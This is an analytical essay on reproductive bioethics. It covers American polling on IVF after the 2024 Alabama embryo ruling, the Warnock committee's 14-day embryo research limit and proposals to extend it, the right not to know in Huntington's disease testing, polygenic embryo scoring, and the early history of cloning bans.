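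### Alabama and the unsettled half of the verdict

In May 2024 Gallup asked for the first time whether IVF was morally acceptable. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82% of Americans said it was and 10% said it was wrong. Of the practices on Gallup's list, only birth control was more widely accepted. But 49% said it was acceptable to destroy frozen embryos created by IVF, and 43% said it was not. The Christian Post's *Americans split on morality of destroying frozen embryos created via IVF* reports that the poll had 1,024 respondents and a margin of error of four points, so the six-point lead could be chance.

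Gallup asked because of a court ruling in Alabama. Britain had passed a national law on embryos in 1990, following the Warnock committee's report, but the United States had left much of the subject to the states. On 16 February 2024, in a wrongful-death case over frozen embryos, the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that embryos outside the womb were children under state law. Clinics stopped offering IVF, since a laboratory accident or a decision to discard an embryo might now make them liable for a child's death. Within weeks the Republican-controlled legislature passed a law protecting clinics from prosecution and lawsuits, and the Republican governor, Kay Ivey, supported it as a help to couples "hoping and praying to be parents". The law let clinics resume IVF but left unresolved whether a frozen embryo is a child.

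Churches and politicians have since moved further apart. In 2024 the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, considered a resolution stating that IVF "most often engages in the destruction of embryonic human life" (quoted in AFA Action's *Americans divided on the morality of killing frozen embryos created through IVF*). Campaigning for president that year, Donald Trump promised to make insurers pay for IVF. Once in office, he ordered his advisers in February 2025 to find ways to make it cheaper, and in October he announced discounts on fertility drugs and new guidance for employers, but he did not require insurers to cover treatment. The US Catholic bishops objected to the plan because IVF leads to the freezing and destruction of embryos.

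Sielicki, writing for the anti-abortion group Live Action in *Gallup poll shows Americans are confused about IVF*, infers from the gap between 82% and 49% that the 33% who make up the difference do not understand that IVF destroys embryos. Some of them probably don't. American clinics commonly create several embryos, transfer some and freeze the rest, as Cromer points out in *Embryo Personhood's IVF Problem*. But a person can know this and still hold both views, because IVF does not have to work that way. Walters noted in 1979 that doctors could avoid much of the problem by fertilizing one egg at a time and freezing the other eggs.

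Many people also seem to judge the destruction of an embryo by the purpose it serves. In Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, from May 2026, 59% accepted medical research using stem cells from human embryos, although obtaining those cells usually destroys the embryo. Two years earlier, ten points fewer had accepted destroying frozen IVF embryos. Gallup did not ask about IVF in 2026, so this poll cannot show whether approval of IVF has lasted. Approval of birth control fell to 83%, the lowest Gallup has recorded.

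People who disapprove of a practice do not always want it banned, either. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) reports that only a quarter of adults wanted to make it illegal to destroy IVF embryos, about a third opposed such a law, and four in ten had no preference. In Gallup's 2024 poll, 63% of weekly churchgoers accepted IVF and 62% wanted legal protection for embryos, so at least a quarter of them held both positions. Ramsey had expected people who valued embryos to reject IVF altogether.

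Americans have disagreed about discarding embryos for nearly as long as IVF has existed. In August 1978 American women were split 45% to 40% on letting doctors discard spare embryos, and in 2024 American adults were split 49% to 43% on destroying frozen ones. The questions and samples differed, but there is no sign that people moved closer to agreement over those 46 years. A reader of the 1978 polls could have predicted both that Americans would accept couples having children through IVF and that they would still disagree about the embryos. It would have been harder to predict that this disagreement could close a state's clinics, as it did in Alabama, when four out of five Americans approved of what the clinics were doing.

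## Ethics commissions and the 14-day rule, 1979 to 2026

IVF let scientists watch a living human embryo in a dish, and researchers wanted to study the embryos that clinics did not transfer. Since 1990, British law has allowed this research for up to 14 days after fertilization, and most countries that permit embryo research have adopted the same limit. The limit came from two government committees, one American and one British, that had to recommend a rule even though neither could settle what an embryo is.

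### The American board

The US moratorium on funding IVF research began in August 1975, and according to Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research*, American experiments virtually ceased. The health department's rules barred it from funding such work until an Ethics Advisory Board had advised on whether it was acceptable. In May 1978 the board agreed to review a single application. Louise Brown was born two months later, and in September the health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the board to consider IVF as a whole.

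The Ethics Advisory Board's thirteen members included doctors, lawyers, a department-store executive, the philosopher Sissela Bok and the theologian Richard McCormick, who wanted to give embryos the benefit of the doubt. They held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters, postcards and statements. Their report, published in May 1979, cites an estimate that only 37% of fertilized eggs survive to birth. Some people used such figures to make the weak argument that discarding an embryo merely repeats what nature does. By the same reasoning, high infant mortality in earlier centuries would have made it acceptable to kill infants.

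The board held that an embryo is "entitled to profound respect" but not necessarily to the full rights of a person. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later quoted this passage. The board found research acceptable for up to 14 days after fertilization. Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board Panel Tests Test Tube Baby* reports that the board wanted federal money to go only to research that would produce important information scientists could not get any other way. An embryo starts to attach to the womb at about day 6 and finishes by about day 14, though the magazine describes the 14 days as the period before implantation.

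The advice had little effect. The government disbanded the board, and according to the National Academies, this blocked federally funded research on IVF and embryos. American scientists could still use private money, and no federal law limited how long they could grow embryos.

### Sixteen people without an agreed answer

The British government appointed its own committee in July 1982. Mary Warnock, a philosopher, chaired it, and the other fifteen members included two obstetricians, two general practitioners, a neurologist, a psychiatrist, a theologian, two social workers and three people who worked in law. One member, Anne McLaren, was a biologist who had helped grow mouse embryos in a dish in 1958 and transfer them to female mice, which gave birth to healthy young. The committee asked for evidence from as many organizations as it could but regretted not hearing from more minority groups.

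The committee published its conclusions in the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually known as the Warnock report. Its members went directly to the question of how it is right to treat an embryo, and chose not to decide when an embryo becomes a person. They thought the question of personhood only looked factual, and that any answer would mix facts with moral judgments. By contrast, the Harvard committee of 1968 had changed who counted as dead and left doctors to draw the conclusions.

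All sixteen members agreed that the law should give human embryos some protection, and that nobody should use them in research that could succeed with animals or by other means. But the neurologist and both social workers opposed all research on embryos. Four others, including the theologian, accepted research on embryos left over from treatment but not the creation of embryos for research. The other nine favoured allowing both.

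Opponents of creating embryos for research argued that it made no sense to give an embryo a special status and then create it with no chance of implanting. They saw a leftover embryo differently, because the doctor who made it had been trying to give a couple a child. The majority replied that neither kind of embryo would ever reach a womb, so neither had any prospect of life. They also had practical reasons, since scientists cannot study fertilization without sometimes producing an embryo, and leftover embryos tend to be weaker because doctors transfer the best ones. The opponents accepted that their position would slow research but thought the delay was justified.

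The committee recommended that scientists should need a licence to work on embryos outside the body, and that working without one should be a crime. It also recommended that nobody be allowed to transfer an embryo to a woman after using it in research. It wanted Parliament, rather than the licensing body, to decide whether scientists could create embryos for research.

### Why fourteen days

The members acknowledged that an embryo develops continuously and that no stage matters more than the others, so biology alone could not supply a limit. They still wanted "some precise decision" in order to calm public anxiety. The organizations and individuals who gave evidence had proposed limits that differed by more than two weeks:

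| Proposed limit | Who favoured it |
|---|---|
| About day 6, when implantation begins | Some of the groups that gave evidence |
| About days 11 to 13, when implantation ends | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| Day 14 | British Medical Association |
| Day 17, when the nervous system starts to form | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| A few days before day 22 or 23, when the neural tube starts to close | Some people who thought only the capacity for pain mattered |

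The committee chose day 14 because of the *primitive streak*, a heap of cells that appears at one end of the embryo on about day 14 or 15. Occasionally two streaks form, and the embryo can become identical twins. After this stage it can no longer become twins, so the committee treated the streak as the start of an individual's development and set the limit just before it. A 14-day embryo also has no nervous system, since the groove that develops into the spinal cord appears at about day 17.

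The argument from twinning is weaker than it first appears. A plant that a gardener can divide in two is still one living plant before she divides it. Parents who believe that an embryo has the rights of a child would hardly change their minds on learning that it might become two children. And even if an individual does begin at day 15, we still need an argument about what anyone owes it at that stage.

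The argument from pain is stronger, but it supports a later limit than day 14. According to the committee, it would allow research until about the end of the third week, and perhaps for much longer, because the nervous system starts to function considerably later in pregnancy.

Warnock had moral and practical reasons for a limit as well as embryological ones. In the foreword, she and her colleagues wrote that people generally want some barriers that nobody may cross, and that a society without any, in matters of birth and death, would have no moral scruples. She also wanted a limit that officials could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her as saying that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records." A *bright-line rule* like this one sets a sharp limit that is easy to check, since an inspector can compare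 a laboratory's records with a calendar. If the rule mentioned only the primitive streak, the inspector would have to examine the embryo, and two experts might disagree about what they saw.

But everyone can also count to 10 or to 28, so the practical argument is a good reason to set a numerical limit, though not to set it at 14. BioEdge presents Warnock as admitting that 14 was arbitrary, but it also quotes her as denying that the committee "drew it out of a hat". She was right, because the moral arguments narrowed the choice to a range of a couple of weeks, and enforcement required a single number within it. This is a reasonable way to choose a limit for people who already think that respect for an embryo can be weighed against the benefits of research. It offers almost nothing to the three members who opposed all research, since they thought an experiment on day 1 was as wrong as one on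 day 15.

### The Act of 1990 and the easy decades

Parliament was slow to adopt the recommendations. In 1985 Enoch Powell's bill to stop embryo research passed an early vote in the House of Commons by 238 to 66, but ran out of time. The Warnock report still became the basis of British legislation (Hammond-Browning, 2015, *Ethics, embryos and evidence*). The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set the limit at whichever comes first, 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, the biological event that had suggested that number. The Act also allowed scientists to create embryos for research, and it set up a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Germany banned harmful research on embryos in the same year.

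The limit then held for decades, partly because it hardly restricted scientists. Most experiments failed well before day 14, and when the National Academies reviewed the field, they were impressed that researchers could keep a human embryo alive for "a week or longer". The rule did more to reassure people about the distant future. Warnock's committee had cited it in reply to fears of the ectogenesis that Haldane had imagined. The committee thought ectogenesis was too far off to predict, but noted that its proposed limit would make it a crime.

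*Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025), a commentary in the *Hastings Center Report*, calls the rule a notable success in science policy because it is clear and stable and has fostered public trust. Clarity is a merit of the rule, but its stability before 2016 is weak evidence of success, because scientists could not yet keep embryos alive in the lab long enough to break it. The Progress Educational Trust (PET), a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, argues in a statement by its director, Sarah Norcross, that the limit also discourages shorter experiments that come anywhere near 14 days, because researchers find it harder to get permission and funding for them.

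### What changed after 2016

In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for about 13 days and then ended the experiments to stay within the rule. Later that year PET held a conference on whether to extend the limit. PET's *The Warnock report and the 14-day rule* describes how Warnock attended and recalled how her committee had worked.

Until 2021, the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, listed growing embryos beyond 14 days among prohibited activities. That year it removed this from the list without proposing a new limit. *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows, notes that the society recommended meaningful public engagement to inform any change in regulation. The society's guidelines cannot override national law, so researchers in Britain still had to stop at day 14.

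The HFEA went further in 2024 and proposed extending the limit to 28 days. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the proposal at a conference marking forty years since the Warnock report. Supporters of the change say that scientists know very little about the third and fourth weeks of development. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* lists what they hope to learn, including why many pregnancies miscarry early and how heart defects and spina bifida arise. These hopes are plausible, but nobody can yet say how many treatments would follow.

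Like the old limit, the proposed limit of 28 days is a number with a biological marker near it. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a summary of an article in favour of the change, gives the marker as the closure of the neural tube, which later forms the brain and spinal cord. Supporters add that this stage comes before any sensation. But an embryo of 28 days is well past the stage at which it could become twins, so anyone who accepted the old limit because an individual begins at about day 15 would have to give up that reason to accept the new one. Supporters of the new limit are relying on the argument from pain, which was never a reason to choose day 14.

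PET concludes that the British public is open to an extension, citing a 2017 YouGov poll, a 2022 Ipsos survey and a 2023 public dialogue. PET supports the change and commissioned the Ipsos survey itself. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that advises on medical ethics, more cautiously describes "some public support". In early 2025 the council began its own review of the limit, which it said was meant to give the government evidence and options rather than argue for one outcome. Its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) announced a meeting of more than 100 people from across the country. The council also wrote nine short audio dramas about three possible futures for the rule, available on its *Public dialogue* page. In one, a father and daughter disagree about embryo research and their Christian faith. In another, a woman asks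 her aunt, a doctor, about research on repeated miscarriage.

The council planned to publish its final report in autumn 2026. At the start of December the British limit was still 14 days, two years after the regulator had asked for 28.

### Embryos without a first day

Scientists can now also make *embryo models*, clusters of cells grown from stem cells that imitate an early embryo. No egg is fertilized, so there is no day of fertilization to count from. Models can also develop faster than embryos. In 2023 a team in Israel reported models that resembled a 14-day embryo after about eight days of growth. Warnock's rule was enforceable because days are easy to count, but a day count is of little use for judging how far a model has developed.

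British law does not cover these models. Since 2024 scientists have had a voluntary code, which PET wrote with Cambridge Reproduction, a research network. The Nuffield Council thinks this may not be enough if models develop troubling features, such as a capacity to feel pain. But it opposes treating them as embryos, noting that such a legal interpretation has effectively halted the research in Australia. It wants Parliament to state that models and embryos are different, to ban implanting a model in a woman or an animal, and to let a regulator try out rules on a small scale.

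The question is also open elsewhere. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses what the next revision of French bioethics law might mean for embryo models. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, September 2026) presents an ethical framework by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues. Anyone deciding whether a model deserves the same protection as an embryo can't easily avoid saying what makes an embryo matter. Warnock's committee was able to avoid this because fertilization gave it a clear starting point and a date.

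### Do limits move whenever they begin to bind?

Some opponents of embryo research think this history proves that such limits are worthless. Scientists accepted 14 days while their embryos were dying in the first or second week, and began asking for more time almost as soon as they could use it. To these opponents, a 15-day embryo is the same kind of thing as it was in 1984, and the only change is that scientists now give up more research by leaving it alone. The members of Warnock's committee who opposed creating embryos had similarly warned that once people stepped onto this "slippery slope", nobody could set an end to the dangers.

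On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research. Dutch law had allowed research only on leftover embryos, the restriction Warnock's four dissenters had wanted. The bill's supporters argued, as Warnock's majority had, that researchers could not study the moments after fertilization in leftover embryos. *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d’embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026), from the Catholic news site Aleteia, reports that Senator Ilse Bezaan called the bill morally reprehensible and warned that it would lead to further steps. But Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) notes that the bill keeps the 14-day maximum and still forbids implanting these embryos, cloning people and making inheritable genetic changes. The bill was still awaiting royal assent on 1 December, according to The Blaze's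 *The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026).

Defenders of revision reply that changing a rule in public is different from letting it gradually weaken. Devaney, who chairs the Nuffield Council's working group on the 14-day rule, notes in *Regulate to Innovate* (2026) that the 1990 Act has survived earlier upheavals in bioscience because legislators amended it. Devaney thinks the amendments worked because legislators kept to ethical principles such as respect for donors' wishes. Warnock's committee had expected change too, warning that medical science and public opinion might "advance with startling rapidity". It also saw a danger in passing laws too quickly where the public had not reached agreement.

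Whether this reply succeeds depends on what the limit was for. If the committee was weighing respect for embryos against the benefits of research, it is reasonable to weigh them again once the benefits have grown, and a new limit could be consistent with the original reasoning. If day 14 marked the point at which an individual begins, better laboratory methods are no reason to move it. The Warnock report contains both ideas, because it accepted that benefits could outweigh respect for embryos but defended the particular day by referring to the start of an individual. People who supported the rule for different reasons in 1990 could therefore disagree now about whether to extend it.

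The opponents are right that pressure to change the limit began as soon as it started to constrain research, and that most of it came from scientists, their regulator and charities that support their work. But ten years later, neither Britain nor the Netherlands had changed the limit. Holding a public review rebuts the opponents' charge convincingly only if the review can end in a refusal. By December 2026, the British government had neither accepted nor rejected the proposal to extend the limit to 28 days.

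## Genetic testing and the right not to know, 1983 to 2026

Genetic testing needs only a blood sample, but a healthy person may learn from it that she will develop an incurable illness in twenty years. Doctors first faced this problem with Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that destroys nerve cells, usually from middle age. Patients lose control of their movements, their thinking and behaviour deteriorate, and they die on average about 19 years after the first symptoms.

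One faulty copy of a single gene is enough to cause Huntington's disease, so each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. For most of the twentieth century, these children could only wait to see whether they became ill. In 1983 researchers found a *marker*, a stretch of DNA so close to the still unknown gene that parents usually pass on both together. By comparing blood samples from several relatives, a laboratory could work out which version of the marker accompanied the disease in that family, and whether a healthy member had inherited it. A few clinics offered this test from 1986. *The Tiresias complex* (Wexler, 1992) put the chance that the marker and the gene had become separated at 2% to 4%. In 1993 researchers found the gene. The fault is a short DNA sequence that repeats too many times, and a laboratory could now count the repeats in one person's blood without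 samples from relatives.

Before the Huntington's test, doctors had given bad prognoses mostly to people who were already ill or who could do something about the danger. The test predicted with near certainty, decades ahead, whether healthy people would develop the disease, but there was no treatment to offer them. As *Exploring mutation carriers' preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* points out, people who test positive still do not know when the disease will start or how fast it will progress.

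### What people said they would do, and what they did

Researchers surveyed people at risk of Huntington's disease before most of them could take the predictive test. In an American survey of 155 people at 50% risk, 63% said they would take it even if there was no treatment. In Belgium, *Attitudes towards predictive testing in Huntington's disease* (Evers-Kiebooms, Cassiman and van den Berghe, 1987) found that fewer people planned to take it than in many earlier surveys.

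Demand turned out to be much lower. British centres gave results to only 248 people between 1987 and 1990. Baig, Strong and colleagues (2016), in *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*, counted 9,407 British tests from 1993 to 2014 and estimated that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk had taken one. Nobody has a full list of people at risk, so they assumed 4.2 such people for every patient, a ratio from Australian family records, and added those who became eligible during the period. Other plausible assumptions give figures between 14% and 27%. They also collected results from elsewhere:

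| Population and period | Tests | Estimated uptake |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 1994–2014 | about 8,400 | 17.4% |
| Northern Ireland, 1990–2009 | 212 | 12–15% |
| Victoria, Australia, 1996–2003 | 333 | 15.4% |
| Canada, 1987–2000 | 1,061 | 18% |
| Netherlands, 1987–1997 | 752 | 24% |
| Greece, 1995–2008 | 256 | 8.6% |
| France, 1993–1999 | 409 | 5% |
| Slovenia, 1997–2007 | 68 | 44.7% |

Only the first three figures allow for the growing number of people at risk. The Slovenian researchers compared the number of tests with the number of people already in registries and medical records, which makes uptake look higher than it was.

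The surveys reached people who knew they were at risk, while the British estimate includes people who have never heard that a relative has the disease, so the fall from 63% to 17% does not show that people changed their minds. Following the same people gives better evidence. *Decreasing uptake of predictive testing for Huntington's disease in a German centre* (Bernhardt, Schwan and colleagues, 2008) studied 478 people who came for counselling between 1993 and 2004. At the outset 71% wanted the test, but fewer went through with it. The *Protocol for stage 2 of the GaP study*, a plan for research on a bone disease, cites earlier work on Huntington's in which some people who intended to take the test never did, but everyone who took it had intended to.

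### Why so many people declined

One possible explanation is that the early test required relatives to give blood and undergo neurological examinations, and its result could be wrong. Wexler, who directed Columbia University's testing programme, thought demand might well increase once laboratories could test for the gene directly. In Britain demand fell, from an average of 535 tests a year on adults at 50% risk between 1994 and 1998 to 362 a year between 1999 and 2014. Some of the early tests probably went to people who had been waiting for a better method, but a more convenient and accurate test did not lead the rest to get tested.

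People who declined testing mostly gave reasons that a better test would not change. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019) reports that as many as 90% of people with an affected parent choose not to be tested. In the study it announced, 66% of those who declined mentioned the lack of an effective treatment, and the same share mentioned that they could not undo the knowledge. The length and burden of the testing process concerned 39% and 41% respectively, although Physician's Weekly reports that few were concerned about them.

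Much of the gap may exist because people who decline the test can change their minds later, while those who take it can't unlearn the result. A survey question such as "Would you take this test?" sets no date, so a person can sincerely answer yes and then put the test off indefinitely. Wexler suggests another reason for the high figures. In a society that regards knowledge as good, she writes, people feel they need a scientific excuse for refusing it, and preferring not to know has been "an unpopular point of view since the age of reason". If so, some respondents may have given the answer that sounded responsible.

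People also misjudged what they would do with the result. Wexler's evidence is anecdotal, from her own programme and from colleagues abroad, but consistent. People asked for the test to decide whether to marry, study or change jobs, but when counsellors pressed them, the decision usually turned out not to depend on the result. After the test, both groups changed their lives less than they had expected. At Johns Hopkins University, some people whose risk had risen to at least 96% soon rated it close to 50% again. They said the test was wrong, or that God or science would save them.

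Advance surveys therefore predicted poorly how people would use this option. They may have been better at measuring whether people wanted the option to exist, since a person can be glad that a test is available and never take it. People were predicting their own conduct, so the surveys' failure mostly concerns practice, not opinion or law. It should still make us cautious about the 1978 Gallup poll in which 53% of Americans said they would be willing to use IVF.

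### A new right

In the early 1960s most American doctors preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Over the next two decades patients won the right to know their diagnosis, and by the 1990s some were asking for protection from being told. Wexler advised counsellors to treat taking the Huntington's test and refusing it as equally legitimate.

Two international documents of 1997 turned this advice into a *right not to know*, a person's claim not to be told about their own genetic risks. Article 10(2) of the Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights, entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but also provides that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". Article 5(c) of UNESCO's Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights calls for respect for each person's right to decide whether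 to learn the results of a genetic examination. The declaration is not legally binding, and the treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, which do not include Britain or Germany. The treaty also lets national law restrict the right, either in exceptional cases for the patient's own good or where necessary to protect public health or other people's rights.

The legal scholar Roberto Andorno gave the best-known defence of the right in 2004. As *The Right to Know* summarizes it, a doctor or researcher who discloses unwanted information takes a decision about that information away from the person it concerns. A doctor who justifies this as preventing harm is being paternalistic, like the doctors who used to hide cancer diagnoses from patients. Andorno accepted two limits. People must actively say they do not want to know, because doctors should otherwise assume they do. The right also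 gives way when someone else faces serious harm.

Critics argue that it is incoherent to defend ignorance by appealing to autonomy. In their view, a woman who chooses a career and has children without knowing that she will be ill at 45 is planning her life on false assumptions, and would plan it better if she knew. Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, replies that declining a genetic test does not undermine *self-authorship*, a person's ability to shape her own life, which Bortolotti regards as a key part of autonomy. This reply is convincing for most people who decline the Huntington's test, because they already know that their risk is 50% and can save money or put off having children with both outcomes in mind. It is much less convincing for someone who does not know she is at risk.

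Davies and Savulescu (2020), in *The Right Not to Know*, trace the dispute to two ideas of autonomy. Defenders of the right usually take autonomy to mean doing what one wants, while opponents take it to mean a duty to govern oneself. Davies and Savulescu argue that the defenders' idea cannot justify an unlimited right and that the opponents' idea cannot justify rejecting the right altogether.

A person's ignorance can also affect other people. An airline pilot at risk of Huntington's arguably owes it to his passengers to find out whether he will develop it, because the disease may impair his judgment before it affects his movement. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, accepts that people can have such obligations but denies that they cancel the right not to know. The right protects patients against medical professionals, and there are good reasons to let patients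 control what doctors tell them even if some use that control badly. On this view, the pilot may be wrong to refuse the test, but his doctor would still not be entitled to force the result on him. The airline could ground him without telling him anything about his genes.

### One result, two diagnoses

Relatives create a harder problem, because they share genes. Suppose Ruth has Huntington's disease and her son Daniel has decided not to be tested. His adult daughter Emma wants children and asks for the test. Daniel's risk is 50% and Emma's is 25%, ignoring the slight fall in Daniel's risk with every healthy year.

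If Emma tests positive and the disease does not run in her mother's family, she must have inherited the mutation from Daniel. She then knows that her father will probably become ill, although he asked not to know. A negative result also changes Daniel's risk, lowering it from one in two to one in three. In 100 such families, the father would carry the mutation in 50 and would have passed it to the daughter in 25. A negative result rules out those 25 families, and the father is a carrier in 25 of the remaining 75.

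This situation is not rare. Baig and colleagues counted 642 British tests on people at 25% risk. In their 1994 international guidelines, patients' organizations and neurologists urged families and counsellors to look for a solution together. Most of the patients' representatives thought that if this failed, the adult child's right to know should come first. This seems correct, since Daniel has a right not to be told, and that doesn't seem to entitle him to keep Emma from learning about her own body. But he may guess the result from her face, or from her decision not to have children.

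Couples could get around this problem during pregnancy with *exclusion testing*, which checks only whether the fetus inherited the relevant piece of chromosome 4 from the affected grandparent or the healthy one. If it came from the healthy grandparent, the fetus is almost certainly safe. If it came from the affected one, the fetus has the same 50% risk as the parent, who learns nothing new about their own risk. The couple must decide whether to abort a fetus that may well be healthy, and Wexler reports that for some parents, doing so was like aborting themselves. She adds that most people who chose exclusion testing did so because the marker test could not give them an answer about themselves, rather than because they preferred not to know.

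### When doctors already have the information

Someone who declines a Huntington's test knows what she is declining, but refusing genetic information knowingly became harder once laboratories could read all of a patient's genes at once. A laboratory looking for the cause of a child's seizures might also find a mutation that raises the risk of breast cancer, a result called an *incidental finding*. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommended that laboratories deliberately check 56 genes whenever they sequenced a patient's genome for medical reasons, and report dangerous mutations to the doctor whatever the patient's age or wishes. A patient who did not want this information would have had to refuse sequencing altogether. The college argued that the duty to warn people about preventable harm outweighed concerns about autonomy.

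After strong criticism, the college changed its position in 2014 and recommended that patients be able to opt out of the extra analysis beforehand. Its list leaves out Huntington's and focuses on conditions that doctors can treat or help prevent, such as inherited cancers and heart disease. The main reason people gave for refusing the Huntington's test does not apply to these findings, yet the college still had to allow refusal. The new rule is close to Andorno's, because the laboratory does the extra analysis unless the patient declines it.

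His rule fails when a person cannot refuse information without first learning that it exists, as in the British case of a woman known in court as ABC. *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust & Ors* (2020), in the Quarterly Medical Law Review, recounts that her father killed his wife in 2007 and was detained in a hospital after his conviction for manslaughter. Doctors there found that he had Huntington's disease. He would not let them tell ABC, who was pregnant. She found out by accident after the birth, later tested positive, and sued on the ground that she would have ended the pregnancy if she had known in time.

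In February 2020 the High Court held that one of the hospital trusts had owed ABC a duty. According to HKU Centre for Medical Ethics and Law's *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust and others*, the trust had to weigh her interest in knowing against her father's confidentiality and the public interest in confidentiality generally, and then act on the outcome. UK Human Rights Blog's *Doctor/patient confidentiality in genetic disease case* (2020) overstates this as a duty to inform her. PHG Foundation's *After ABC v St George's* (2020) notes that the duty is narrower than the professional guidance doctors already followed, and applies only where staff have a close relationship with the person at risk. ABC had such a relationship because she had taken part in family therapy with her father at the trust.

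ABC still lost. The judge found that the trust had not breached its duty, and that ABC had not proved she would have had an abortion. The court had to decide what she would have done with knowledge she did not have. Researchers in the 1980s had asked survey respondents to make the same kind of judgment about themselves.

Newborn babies cannot state a preference either. *Incidental findings of uncertain significance* quotes a list of harms that genetic testing might do to children, including damage to their self-esteem, discrimination, and the loss of a choice they could have made as adults. Most newborn sequencing programmes try to avoid these harms by looking only for treatable childhood conditions. England's Generation Study, which aims to sequence 100,000 babies, does this. But researchers on BabySeq, an American trial, abandoned a similar limit after they found that a newborn had a mutation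 that causes cancer in adults. The baby would not need the information for decades, but one of the parents probably had the same mutation and could act on the warning at once. Warning the parent took away the baby's choice not to know, the same choice that Emma's result had threatened to take from her father.

### Scoring embryos

Most common diseases and traits depend on many genes. A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of thousands of DNA variants, each multiplied by the number of copies a person has. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people with their health, height or schooling. Companies now score IVF embryos this way so that parents can choose among them. Unlike germline editing, scoring does not change an embryo's DNA.

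The possible gain is modest. Embryos from the same couple vary about half as much in their scores, measured by variance, as unrelated people do. For five embryos, the expected advantage of the highest scorer over the average of the five is about

1.16 × σ × √(R²/2),

where σ is the trait's standard deviation and R² is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. The standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. If a score explains 5% of the differences, the best of five embryos has an expected advantage of a little under 3 points, and even at 15% it is under 5. The actual child could easily turn out 20 points above or below the forecast. For diseases, companies can honestly advertise large relative reductions that are small in absolute terms. Halving a 2% risk helps one child in a hundred.

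These calculations assume that the score measures the effects of genes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that current scores partly measure social circumstances, because people with similar DNA tend to live in similar places and conditions. Embryos from one couple would grow up in the same home, so the social part of the score doesn't help parents choose between them. The scores also work poorly for people whose ancestors were not European.

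Surveys suggest that Americans separate disease from enhancement. In one published in 2024, about three-quarters approved of screening embryos for the risk of physical illness, but only about a third approved of screening for traits such as intelligence or height. Many prospective parents say they are interested in using the technology, according to Live Science. The Huntington's surveys are a reason to doubt that all of them would, but the comparison is imperfect because the Huntington's test offered people bad news about themselves that they could do nothing about, while a couple with several embryos can act on the scores. People who are already paying for IVF may also find it hard to turn down information about their embryos.

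In 2026 the embryo-testing trade was largely American. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence. One patient paid about $10,000. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that a competitor, Herasight, also offers longevity predictions. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional organizations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. No US federal law restricts which traits parents may screen for.

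British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the HFEA has approved, and may not use polygenic scores to choose between embryos. But patients can ask for their embryos' raw genetic data, and by late 2025 some were sending it to American companies for scoring. In *Embryo testing*, Ilic (2026) asks where to draw the line between information and selection, now that technology can reveal more about embryos than is clinically useful. That line is hard to enforce in Britain, because a couple who have read the scores at home can tell the clinic which embryo they prefer without explaining why.

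## Cloning and germline editing: options that stayed forbidden, 1997 to 2026

Parents who score their embryos can choose only among combinations of genes that chance has produced. Two other techniques would remove that limit. Cloning would let someone have a child with the same genes as an existing person. *Germline editing*, which changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, would let parents make changes to a child's genes that the child's descendants could inherit.

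Most countries that have considered cloning and germline editing still forbid both, so the two technologies are a good test of the claim that people accept every technology in time. Reason magazine relied on a version of that claim when it predicted that people would come to accept genetic enhancement as they had accepted IVF.

### Dolly and the bans

In July 1996 a ewe at the Roslin Institute, near Edinburgh, gave birth to a lamb named Dolly. Scientists there had taken a cell from the udder of a six-year-old sheep, fused it with an egg whose chromosomes they had removed, and placed the resulting embryo in the ewe's womb. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 eggs fused in this way.

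The institute announced the birth in February 1997, and people immediately asked whether anyone would clone a human. In a poll that year, reported by Gallup, 87% of Americans said human cloning would be bad for humanity and 88% said it would be morally wrong. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked his bioethics commission for advice. In June the commission recommended a federal ban on creating a child by cloning. Its main reason was the danger to the child, and it wanted the ban to expire after three to five years so that Congress would have to reconsider the evidence.

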